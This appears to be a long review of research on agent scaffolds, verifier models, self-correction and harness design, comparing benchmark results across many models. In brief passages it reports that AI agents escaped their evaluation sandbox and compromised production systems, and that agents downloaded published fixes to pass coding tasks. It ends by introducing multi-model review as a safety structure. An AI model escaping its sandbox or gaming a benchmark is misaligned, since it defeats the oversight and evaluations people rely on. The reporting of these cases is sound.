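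Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. In their main analysis of 12 pairings of model and business, the team scored 28 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44 points lower). Across all 13 pairings that passed the technical checks, including one not in the main analysis, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one.

In 12 pairings, the single agent's score was clearly above or below the 45% threshold, and the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would do better or worse in ten of them. All ten were above 45%, so always choosing the single agent would have worked as well. In the other two, single agents scored 33% and 34%, and the threshold wrongly predicted that a team would help. The teams scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agents.

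About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi therefore removed the token limit for three pairings, including the two below the threshold. In one of those two, the team caught up with the single agent at 5.5 times its typical token use. In the other, the team still lost by 10 points. The third pairing, the one that had tied before, tied again.

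The team had a serious flaw, because its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions, which only the database agent had. As a result, the database agent exactly followed only 25% of its orders to make a change, when the study's plan required 90%. Some orders named tools that did not exist. A fix raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. The results show that this team was bad at customer service, but a better-built one might do much better.

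Yang and Shi also had a single agent plan and review each turn under the same token limit as the team, which helps to separate the effect of organisation from that of computation. For the phone company with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent scored 36%, the ordinary agent 34% and the team 12%. The planning agent used 5.4 times as many tokens as the ordinary one, about as many as the team, so extra computation alone barely helped here. Dividing the work made the results worse, although the comparison is not exact because the planning agent could see the tool definitions and the team's orchestrator could not.

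The only clear gain appeared when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer. With GPT-5 nano on the airline tasks, the pairing closest to the 45% threshold, the team tied with the single agent under the original simulated customer and beat it by 10 points under a different one. Chance could explain the difference between the two results, but the case shows how easily the choice of simulated customer could decide which side of the threshold a system falls on.

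### Why a gain can seem to fall with its baseline

A plot of a team's gain against the single agent's score will tend to slope downward even if the team has no effect. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so good luck in the single agent's run raises its score and lowers the gain, and bad luck does the reverse.

Suppose every model has a true success rate of 50%, whether it works alone or in a team. On a test of 20 tasks, one model scores 60% alone through good luck and another scores 40% through bad luck, while both of their teams score 50%. The first model appears to lose 10 points by working in a team, and the second appears to gain 10. A plot of these changes against the solo scores would suggest that teams help models that score below 50% alone and hurt those that score above it.

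Yang and Shi derive the size of the effect. If the true slope is β, the measured slope tends towards

λ × β − (1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the variation in baseline scores that reflects real differences between models and not luck. Suppose that the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and that a test of 20 tasks adds noise of about 11 points. Then λ is about 0.76, and the measured slope is −0.24 even if β is zero. A model that scores 40 points higher would seem to gain about 10 points less from a team.

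Kim and colleagues' regression avoids this form of the problem because it predicts each system's score rather than the gain. Their check on 16 model-benchmark pairs is still subject to it.

The solution is to measure capability on tasks other than those used to measure the gain. To measure each model's capability for the airline tasks, Yang and Shi averaged its single-agent scores on the shop and phone company tasks, and they did the same for the other two businesses. Luck on the airline tasks can't affect that average. Noise in the separate measure can't create a slope, though it can still flatten a real one.

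With this measure, the gain fell by 0.41 points for each extra point of capability, with a confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68. The data are compatible with a steep decline, no trend or a moderate rise. Models varied too much from one business to another for 12 pairings to settle the question. The two models with low scores at the phone company averaged 55% and 78% elsewhere, so the task was hard for them, but they were not weak in general.

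The artefact shrinks as tests include more problems. Gao and colleagues found that the gain from a team disappeared for the two best models in data-science programming, and they based each score on 1,000 problems. With that many problems, luck accounts for only about 1% of the variation in baselines, far too little to produce the drop they found.

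## Whether models check better than they solve

A scaffold that uses a model as critic, judge or supervisor works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Sudoku is the usual example. Filling in a grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box.

On other tasks, checking takes the same ability as solving. A model that doesn't know the date of a minor treaty can do little to check a proposed date. Long proofs are hard to check for a different reason. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false statement, every later step can still be valid in itself, so nothing looks wrong on the surface. In a small test on ten invalid proofs, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that a model rejected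 eight when it judged each proof as a whole, and all ten when a scaffold made it go step by step.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the advantage of checking by having models score their own answers and keeping only those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, this is much the same as Lu and colleagues' verifier gain. The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is 25%.

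Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models before any fine-tuning, with 128 sampled answers per question. With some checking methods, such as having the model explain its verdict and give a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap on maths problems grew by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. In the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every checking method, even though these models solved some of the problems.

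Filtering answers helped less on Sudoku than the theory suggests. On 4-by-4 puzzles, it raised the share solved by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8% to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Checking a grid takes few steps, but a model still has to carry them out reliably. On factual questions, none of the four models gained as much as one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% correctly.

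Song and colleagues also used different models as solver and verifier. A more capable verifier increased the gap when the solver stayed the same, while a more capable solver reduced it when the verifier stayed the same, because its mistakes were harder to detect. When a model checks its own answers, an upgrade changes both solver and verifier, so the gap can grow or shrink.

The gap between recognising a fact and recalling it seems to depend on how much a model has read about that fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could recall it, and in most of them recall caught up with more training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real data. They could recall and recognise recent stock-index prices, which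 many sources report, but their recall of winning lottery numbers never fully caught up with their recognition.

This qualifies the result on factual questions but doesn't overturn it. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether models could judge answers a user might propose, while Song and colleagues tested whether models could filter their own answers, which include the mistakes they find most plausible. Recognition also had a weakness that matters for checking: after further training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

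### Checking itself, its relatives and other families

Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to commonsense and science questions. Each model checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family and answers from models in other families. Versions of a model before and after reasoning training counted as separate families.

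Better solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong answers when checking their own work or that of models in the same family. They accepted a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. The gain from self-checking was therefore small and did not rise with ability, while checking across families offered the largest gains. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average and widened the difference between checking within a family and checking across families.

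Gains were also larger on maths and logic problems than on questions that depend on knowledge, which is consistent with what Song and colleagues found for factual questions.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether self-checking improves with ability, but several differences between them could explain this. Song and colleagues used only models without reasoning training. Newer models may already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. In Lu and colleagues' data, the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families did gain more from self-checking than Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

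The two studies also use different units. Song and colleagues found growth only in the relative gap. Lu and colleagues measure gain in percentage points, and Song and colleagues found no trend in those units either.

A stronger model may accept a larger share of its own mistakes even if its judgement hasn't got worse, because it no longer makes the ones that are easy to catch. Work summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are more fundamental.

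The explanation based on spontaneous checking is the least certain of these. A model that writes "let me check" may not be checking anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such steps had little effect on the final answer. A better test would be to remove these steps from a model's reasoning and see whether a separate check then helps more.

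### Self-correction without outside help

Self-refinement requires more of a model than filtering does, because the model has to find mistakes and fix them without spoiling answers that were right. In 2023, models often failed at this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again. On grade-school maths, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

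Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 spoiled right answers on the maths problems more often than it corrected wrong ones. The formula for debate given earlier implies that a strong model that starts at 95.5% gains from revising only if it is over 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

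Some gains from self-refinement came from fuller instructions rather than from the model checking its own work. On a writing task with fixed constraints, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

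*The Calibration Floor* (2026) provides a later example in an exploratory test of two much larger models. A second attempt raised the score of one of them, Hy3, by 8 points on grade-school maths. The whole gain came from repairing the format of first attempts that had no final answer the grader could read, probably because the model ran out of tokens. Where both attempts had a readable answer, no answers changed.

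### Training models to check

If learning to solve problems also taught models to check solutions, developers wouldn't need to train checking separately. Chen and colleagues compared training to solve with training to check on small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions.

| Model | Before | After training to solve | After training to check |
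|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't improve its checking to the same degree. The two smaller models show this clearly, but the largest model's checking improved by nearly the same amount with either kind of training. Training only to check also taught the models to solve. The 7B model averaged 38.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. A developer can therefore train some of the benefit of a checker into the solver, which then needs a checker less.

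Training a verifier is harder for proofs because there is no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had mathematicians score sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded the verifier for giving the same scores. But the verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so they trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real. Adding this model's verdicts to the reward raised its ratings of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

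The proof-writer then trained against this verifier, and about a quarter of its reward was for assessing its own work honestly. As the proof-writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find. To keep the verifier ahead, Shao and colleagues ran many checks on each new proof and trained the verifier on the flaws that further checks confirmed. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The final model, writing and checking proofs in a long search, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human scored 90.

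Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, applies the same loop of writing, checking and revising to open problems. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it on 700 problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and it solved four open questions on its own. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

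*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares recent OpenAI models with and without such a loop, called Rethlas, on three research problems. On the first, GPT-5.5 Pro alone wrote a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 in the loop found a correct one in 44 minutes. On the second, GPT-5.6 Sol alone gave an incomplete answer, but found a counterexample in about five hours in the loop. On the third, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance without the loop, while the loop, with a different verifier, produced a correct proof automatically. The loop still helped the newest of these models, but three selected problems are too few to show a trend, and the comparisons didn't use equal compute with and without the loop.

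### How much the verifier contributes

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia report the most detailed test of the verifier itself. They fine-tuned one version of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model on about 415,000 examples, more than half of them proof checks, and trained another by reinforcement learning to write proofs. They compared the versions as verifiers on 300 proofs. Each version judged every proof eight times, and a proof passed only if the version approved it all eight times. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the verifier would multiply a solver's odds of being right.

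| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Incorrect proofs accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 77.2% | 31.6% | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 12.4% | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 30.9% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |

The two trained versions were most selective as a verifier when combined, because each rejected incorrect proofs that the other accepted. The fine-tuned version accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the other rejected six of those. The factor of 17 is very uncertain because it depends on the two incorrect proofs that both versions accepted.

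This verifier also rejected more than four fifths of the correct proofs, so it would be very bad at marking exams. It still suits a search, because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search, while a wrongly rejected one stays in the pool, where the models can revise it or submit it if they find nothing better.

Nvidia's full system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its verifier and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had each estimated about 32 points, giving too much credit on the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues see this as a blind spot that the models share. This blind spot also affects the table, because the same jury decided which of the 300 proofs were correct.

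*AdvancedMathBench*, by Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses verdicts from human experts. Eleven models wrote proofs for university-level problems and judged 888 model-written proofs. The table lists six of the models, from the weakest solver to the strongest. The factor is again calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Undergraduate problems solved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Factor |
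|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0% | 91.5% | 44.8% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |

The best solver had the highest factor, but the second-best solver checked no better than the weakest model in the table. On 31 harder problems that appeared in both tests, models that solved more also rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). They tended to reject more valid proofs too, so the correlation between solving and overall checking performance was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about routine omissions or choices of notation.

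How strictly a model checks proofs depends partly on its instructions. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at checking competition proofs, though up to 25% less consistent. With better prompts, the small Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Training can improve a small model's ability to check proofs. Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which solved only 27.0% of the undergraduate problems. They tested it on 94 proofs kept out of its training, using a score that balances accepting valid proofs against rejecting invalid ones. It initially scored 61.5, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Rewarding correct verdicts raised its score to 66.4, and also rewarding sound reasons raised it to 69.0. Adding more examples of difficult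 proofs made the model reject too many proofs, and its score fell to 66.4. Adding repaired, correct proofs to the training data raised the score to 79.1, and accepting a proof only after eight approvals in a row raised it to 82.1.

So a model can become better at checking than another model that solves more than twice as many problems. Its lead may come partly from having learned these particular experts' standards, which GPT-5.5 had no chance to learn.

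### Where the feedback comes from

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts revision methods by the source of the criticism, such as the model itself, other models or outside tools. That source should also affect how the gain from revision changes as models improve.

When a model checks its own work, it can catch slips but can't supply knowledge it never had. Upgrading the model improves its checking but also removes the easiest mistakes, and training can build the checking into the first answer. So on a fixed set of tasks, the percentage-point gain from a separate check should eventually shrink. *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that developers can delay this by continuing to train the checker on new mistakes, at least for problems too hard to solve in one attempt.

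When another model does the checking, a developer can upgrade the solver and the checker separately. Upgrading only the solver should reduce the gain from checking, as Song and colleagues found, and upgrading only the checker should increase it. If both improve, the outcome depends on which improves faster and whether they make the same mistakes. A smaller model with the right training may be a better checker than the most capable model.

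Feedback from outside the model, such as a failed test or an error message, gives it information that it didn't have when it wrote its answer. This feedback is no less reliable when the solver and the checker make similar errors, and a stronger model may make better use of it. Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used correct answers as feedback, show roughly how much ideal feedback could add. The table gives the accuracy before and after revision, with the points gained in brackets.

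| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 75.9% → 84.3% (+8.4) | 95.5% → 97.5% (+2.0) |
| Commonsense | 75.8% → 89.7% (+13.9) | 82.0% → 85.5% (+3.5) |
| Facts from several documents | 26.0% → 29.0% (+3.0) | 49.0% → 59.0% (+10.0) |

GPT-4 gained fewer points than GPT-3.5 on the two easier sets and more on the hardest, although that set had only 100 questions. The commonsense results overstate the value of the feedback because those questions are multiple-choice, so a model that learns its answer was wrong can guess again from fewer options. Even with perfect feedback, the gain depends on how many mistakes are left and whether the model can fix them.

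Real tests are less reliable than an answer key, because a wrong program can pass a test suite that doesn't cover its faults. If a stronger model's remaining faults are mostly of that kind, the suite's false positive rate will rise with each upgrade, even if the tests stay the same.

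## What strong models still need from a harness

Test results are one of several things that a model can't supply for itself. No model can run a command, open a file or keep notes from last week's work unless the software around it makes that possible, and a developer has to decide which systems it may access. A harness can also prescribe how the model works, such as by making it write a plan before it acts or review each draft before it finishes. One way to reconcile the views described so far is that better models make only these prescribed steps unnecessary.

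*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* makes a similar distinction. Detailed instructions and retrieval tricks, which compensate for a model's weaknesses, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. The benefit of limiting what each agent has to read, or of separating roles, does not obviously depend on how strong the model is, and any task longer than the model's context window needs some harness. The evidence on teams of agents gives reason to doubt that this holds for separating roles.

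Shaket (2026) argues in *Agent harness engineering* that capabilities move into the model, while permissions, sandboxes and policy have to stay outside it. The article opens with a July 2026 incident in which a frontier lab's agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. A more capable model needs these limits at least as much as a weaker one. But permissions rarely raise benchmark scores, so experiments that measure scores and costs can't show how useful permissions are.

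### Building a harness up from nothing

The most direct test of the split comes from machine-learning engineering. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) used MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its entry would have placed high enough among the human entries. They started with almost no harness and added one part at a time.

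They first compared two ways of calling the same model. In the chat version, the model received the task and an overview of the data and had to write a complete program in one response. If the program crashed, the scaffold sent back the error message. In the agent version, the model could open files, run code and debug it. Both versions had six hours. The agent version did far better with the strong open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and it also helped the weaker Gemma 4. No other change they tried had as large an effect.

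They then added rules for searching through possible solutions, using GLM 5.2 and 24 hours per task. One rule always built on the latest solution, one built on the best so far, one balanced promising solutions against neglected ones, and one started afresh each time. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest gap between two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. When they dropped the rules and let a single session run for 24 hours, the agent won medals significantly more often than under any of the four rules. Its average percentile, however, was not clearly better than under two of them.

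Extra agents didn't help this single-session agent, called Malena. The table gives medal rates on 14 competitions. The agents had to choose which submission to enter without seeing the test scores, so the last column shows how they would have done if they had always chosen their best one.

| Setup | Medals, agents' own choice | Medals, best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
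| One session with sub-agents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three sessions exchanging messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The three sessions that exchanged messages lost almost 20 points by entering the wrong submission. Brilliantov and colleagues think harness designers should work on this selection problem. Selection is a form of verification, so a stronger model may not solve the problem simply by working longer.

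They also ran four published harnesses with the same models, hardware and time limit. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, while the best of the four won them in 47.1%. None of the four significantly beat Malena with any frontier model. With the small Gemma 4 31B, a harness called MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is only slight evidence that weaker models need more structure. The team may also have tuned its own agent better than the other harnesses, though it did fix bugs in them.

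In the logs, the strong models already searched on their own, which may be why the search rules added so little. They built one general pipeline, spent most of the run adjusting it, and concentrated on combining models towards the end.

Malena still has a small harness, which records submissions, shows the remaining time and runs jobs in the background. Each step resends the session's growing history, so Malena's tokens cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for one of the published harnesses. The difference is bearable here because renting the graphics processor for a day costs $24 to $85, but it would matter more in work that doesn't need one.

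### Freehand

In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to general-purpose agents. They argue that a harness's presets help weaker models but constrain the best ones, because the presets are fixed before the model has seen the task. Their harness provides a shell, a memory that the model manages itself, and a meter.

*Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex begins a session with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools, and Freehand with about 350 tokens and one tool. In Freehand, the model sets the time limit for each command and edits its own conversation history, whereas most harnesses condense the history once it reaches a fixed length. After every turn, the meter shows the context size, tokens used, cost and time.

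The tests covered five benchmarks and three models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Freehand beat the model developer's own harness in all 11 pairings of model and benchmark, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. The widest margin was on OSWorld 2.1, which tests desktop computer work. With GPT-6 Astra, Freehand scored 76.2% at $3.96 per task, while Codex scored 68.3% at $14.94.

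Freehand also did better than a harness that had only a shell but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, so having fewer tools can't explain the whole gain. Zeng and colleagues found that the developers' harnesses won again with lower-tier models, as the crutch argument predicts.

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, ran a small version of the experiment at the company Workloft, comparing a prescriptive harness with a minimal one on Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Opus 5.5. The prescriptive harness required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, and it stopped any command after 20 seconds. On seven ordinary tasks, both models passed every time with either harness, and the minimal one was 13 to 17% cheaper. The eighth task included a 35-second build. The models completed it in one of four runs with the prescriptive harness and in all four with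 the minimal one. Haiku did no worse than Opus without the structure, so the results showed no sign that weaker models need more of it, but the tasks were probably too easy for either model to need help.

An experiment by the software developer Naresh Jain shows the reversal most clearly. GPT-6 Sol passed 10 out of 10 with or without the harness, but used 10.5 times as many tokens with it. A cheaper model passed 3 out of 10 alone and 10 out of 10 with the harness. The harness would therefore seem wasteful or essential depending on which model was tested.

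The choice between the two models then depends on price. If the cheaper model uses about as many tokens in the harness as GPT-6 Sol did, it saves money only if its tokens cost less than about a tenth as much as GPT-6 Sol's. Jain's result can't show whether the harness would help GPT-6 Sol on harder work.

### Plans and reviews that helped the strongest model

Starace's results on GAIA count against the idea that prescriptions become unnecessary as models improve. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with a prescriptive scaffold that had a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. This scaffold beat a simple loop of thinking and acting by 28 points with Opus, 22 with the mid-tier Sonnet and 19 with Haiku, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. With the leading models from other companies, the advantage was within the margin of error, at 6 points for Gemini 3.1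 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5.

The structure did change how the models worked. On the harder questions, they made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt with the simple loop and 9 with the planner, actor and rater. After a tool error, attempts reached the right answer 38% of the time with the simple loop and 57% with the three roles.

The simple loop had different tools from the two structured scaffolds, which may partly explain why it did worse. With Opus, both structured scaffolds beat it by similar amounts, even though only one included a reviewer. But the same difference in tools hardly affected GPT-5.5, so tools can't be the only reason.

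Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode turned off, so a forced plan may have replaced thinking that the models would normally do unprompted. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, saw a hint of this in coding. Turning off reasoning in a small Qwen model lowered its score by 11 points in a minimal harness but raised it by 2 and 3 points in two elaborate ones. The 11-point drop amounts to only five of the 45 tasks, though.

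### Changing harnesses and changing nothing

In their main experiment, Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects a coding score more than rerunning the same harness does. Most earlier comparisons included only one run of each combination of model and harness, although repeated runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

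All seven models tried the 45 hardest tasks, and four of them also tried 445 of the rest. The agents had no web access. In early runs that allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same model and harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. The agents edited much the same files after a harness switch as after a rerun.

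The larger set allows firmer limits. The table shows differences in pass rate in percentage points, and a plus sign means the first harness did better.

| Model | Claude Code vs mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

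For eight of the 12 differences, the 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, and the interval excludes a difference of more than 2. The 2-point limit applies only to the average, so a particular model could still score 3 or 4 points higher with one of the two.

The differences between harnesses look smaller for the stronger models, but Opus 5.5 solved over 93% of the tasks in this set with every harness, which left little room for a gap. The hard tasks are more informative, and Opus passed 36 to 38 of those 45 in every run with every harness.

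In one exception, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of how it handles long responses. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue. OpenCode did not, so 34 attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076).

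With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. OpenCode passed 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A team that chose a harness based on either result could easily pick the wrong one for its own model or tasks.

Harnesses differed more in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much per attempt as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in passes. With Opus 5.5, the cost difference was under 10%. Part of the cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step, about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a harness with shorter instructions can still use more tokens in total. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each step resent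 a longer history.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether models do better in their own developer's harness. Each model ran in its developer's harness and in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with many models. The 80 tasks were private or newer than the models' training data, so the models had probably not seen the answers.

| Model | Developer's harness | Neutral harness | Difference (95% interval) |
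|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

These intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equally good. The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. A contrast this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the data. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem with both harnesses.

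The neutral harness was slower. With Opus, it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for Anthropic's harness, though 11 of those 32 runs had already produced a working fix. Based on recorded usage, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Because some usage records are missing, the true ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so either harness could be the cheaper one.

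### Where large differences come from

Two harnesses can produce similar scores even if both help the model a lot. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model run commands, change files and see the results. Comparing them doesn't measure the value of what they share, which Brilliantov and colleagues found matters most. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much between harnesses because one of them discarded the model's earlier reasoning, which is closer to removing the command shell than to rewriting a prompt.

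Some large differences in score between harnesses come from faults in how a harness connects to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the scores of five harnesses using the same model spanned 27.4 points. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

The kind of task may matter too. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that improving the harness raised Claude's performance well above its baseline in interface design and long coding projects. Long projects give a model more chances to lose track of its work than a single software issue does. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on scientific workflows, using four models, and found that neither harness was consistently better.

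But faults and easy tasks can't explain everything. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested strong models on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, and found very large gaps.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| Developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | not tested |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 28.6% |
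| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | 11.1% |

Each score comes from one run of 63 tasks, but the 27-point gap for Claude is about three standard errors, too large to be ordinary variation between runs. PI, a lean harness, was the best of the five for GPT-6 Astra and the worst for Claude Opus 5, so a strong model doesn't automatically do well with less structure. Freehand is also minimal but did better than PI with Claude, so the details of a minimal harness matter.

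Li and colleagues looked for these details in matched runs of the same model and task in OpenHands and PI. The models noticed and responded to most failures, and in 180 of 192 cases they began the response without a prompt from the harness. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use.

PI's shell has no default time limit. In 34 runs across two benchmarks, a command never finished, and the model received no sign that anything was wrong. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this by setting its own time limits. PI also ends a run when a response hits the length limit, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them later earned some credit.

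A rule can help one model and hurt another. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command with its content missing. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code, and the same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* found a limit on repetition essential for very small models. Without it, a model with 0.75 billion parameters produced no output on eight of 18 tasks.

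Time limits, stopping rules and the handling of cut-off responses are hard to classify as either supplying or prescribing. They determine whether the model can detect a problem and has a chance to fix it, but they don't tell it how to think. A better model can make fewer malformed calls and set sensible time limits, as GPT-6 Astra did. It still can't respond to an error that the harness never reports, or continue a run that the harness has ended.

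## Two views on whether safety can rest on structure

Developers also arrange models and software to prevent harm, which often lowers performance. For example, one model might propose an action and three others might review it, with ordinary code carrying it out only if all three approve. The structural safety argument is that such a system is safe because harm would require several failures at once, so nobody has to trust any single model.

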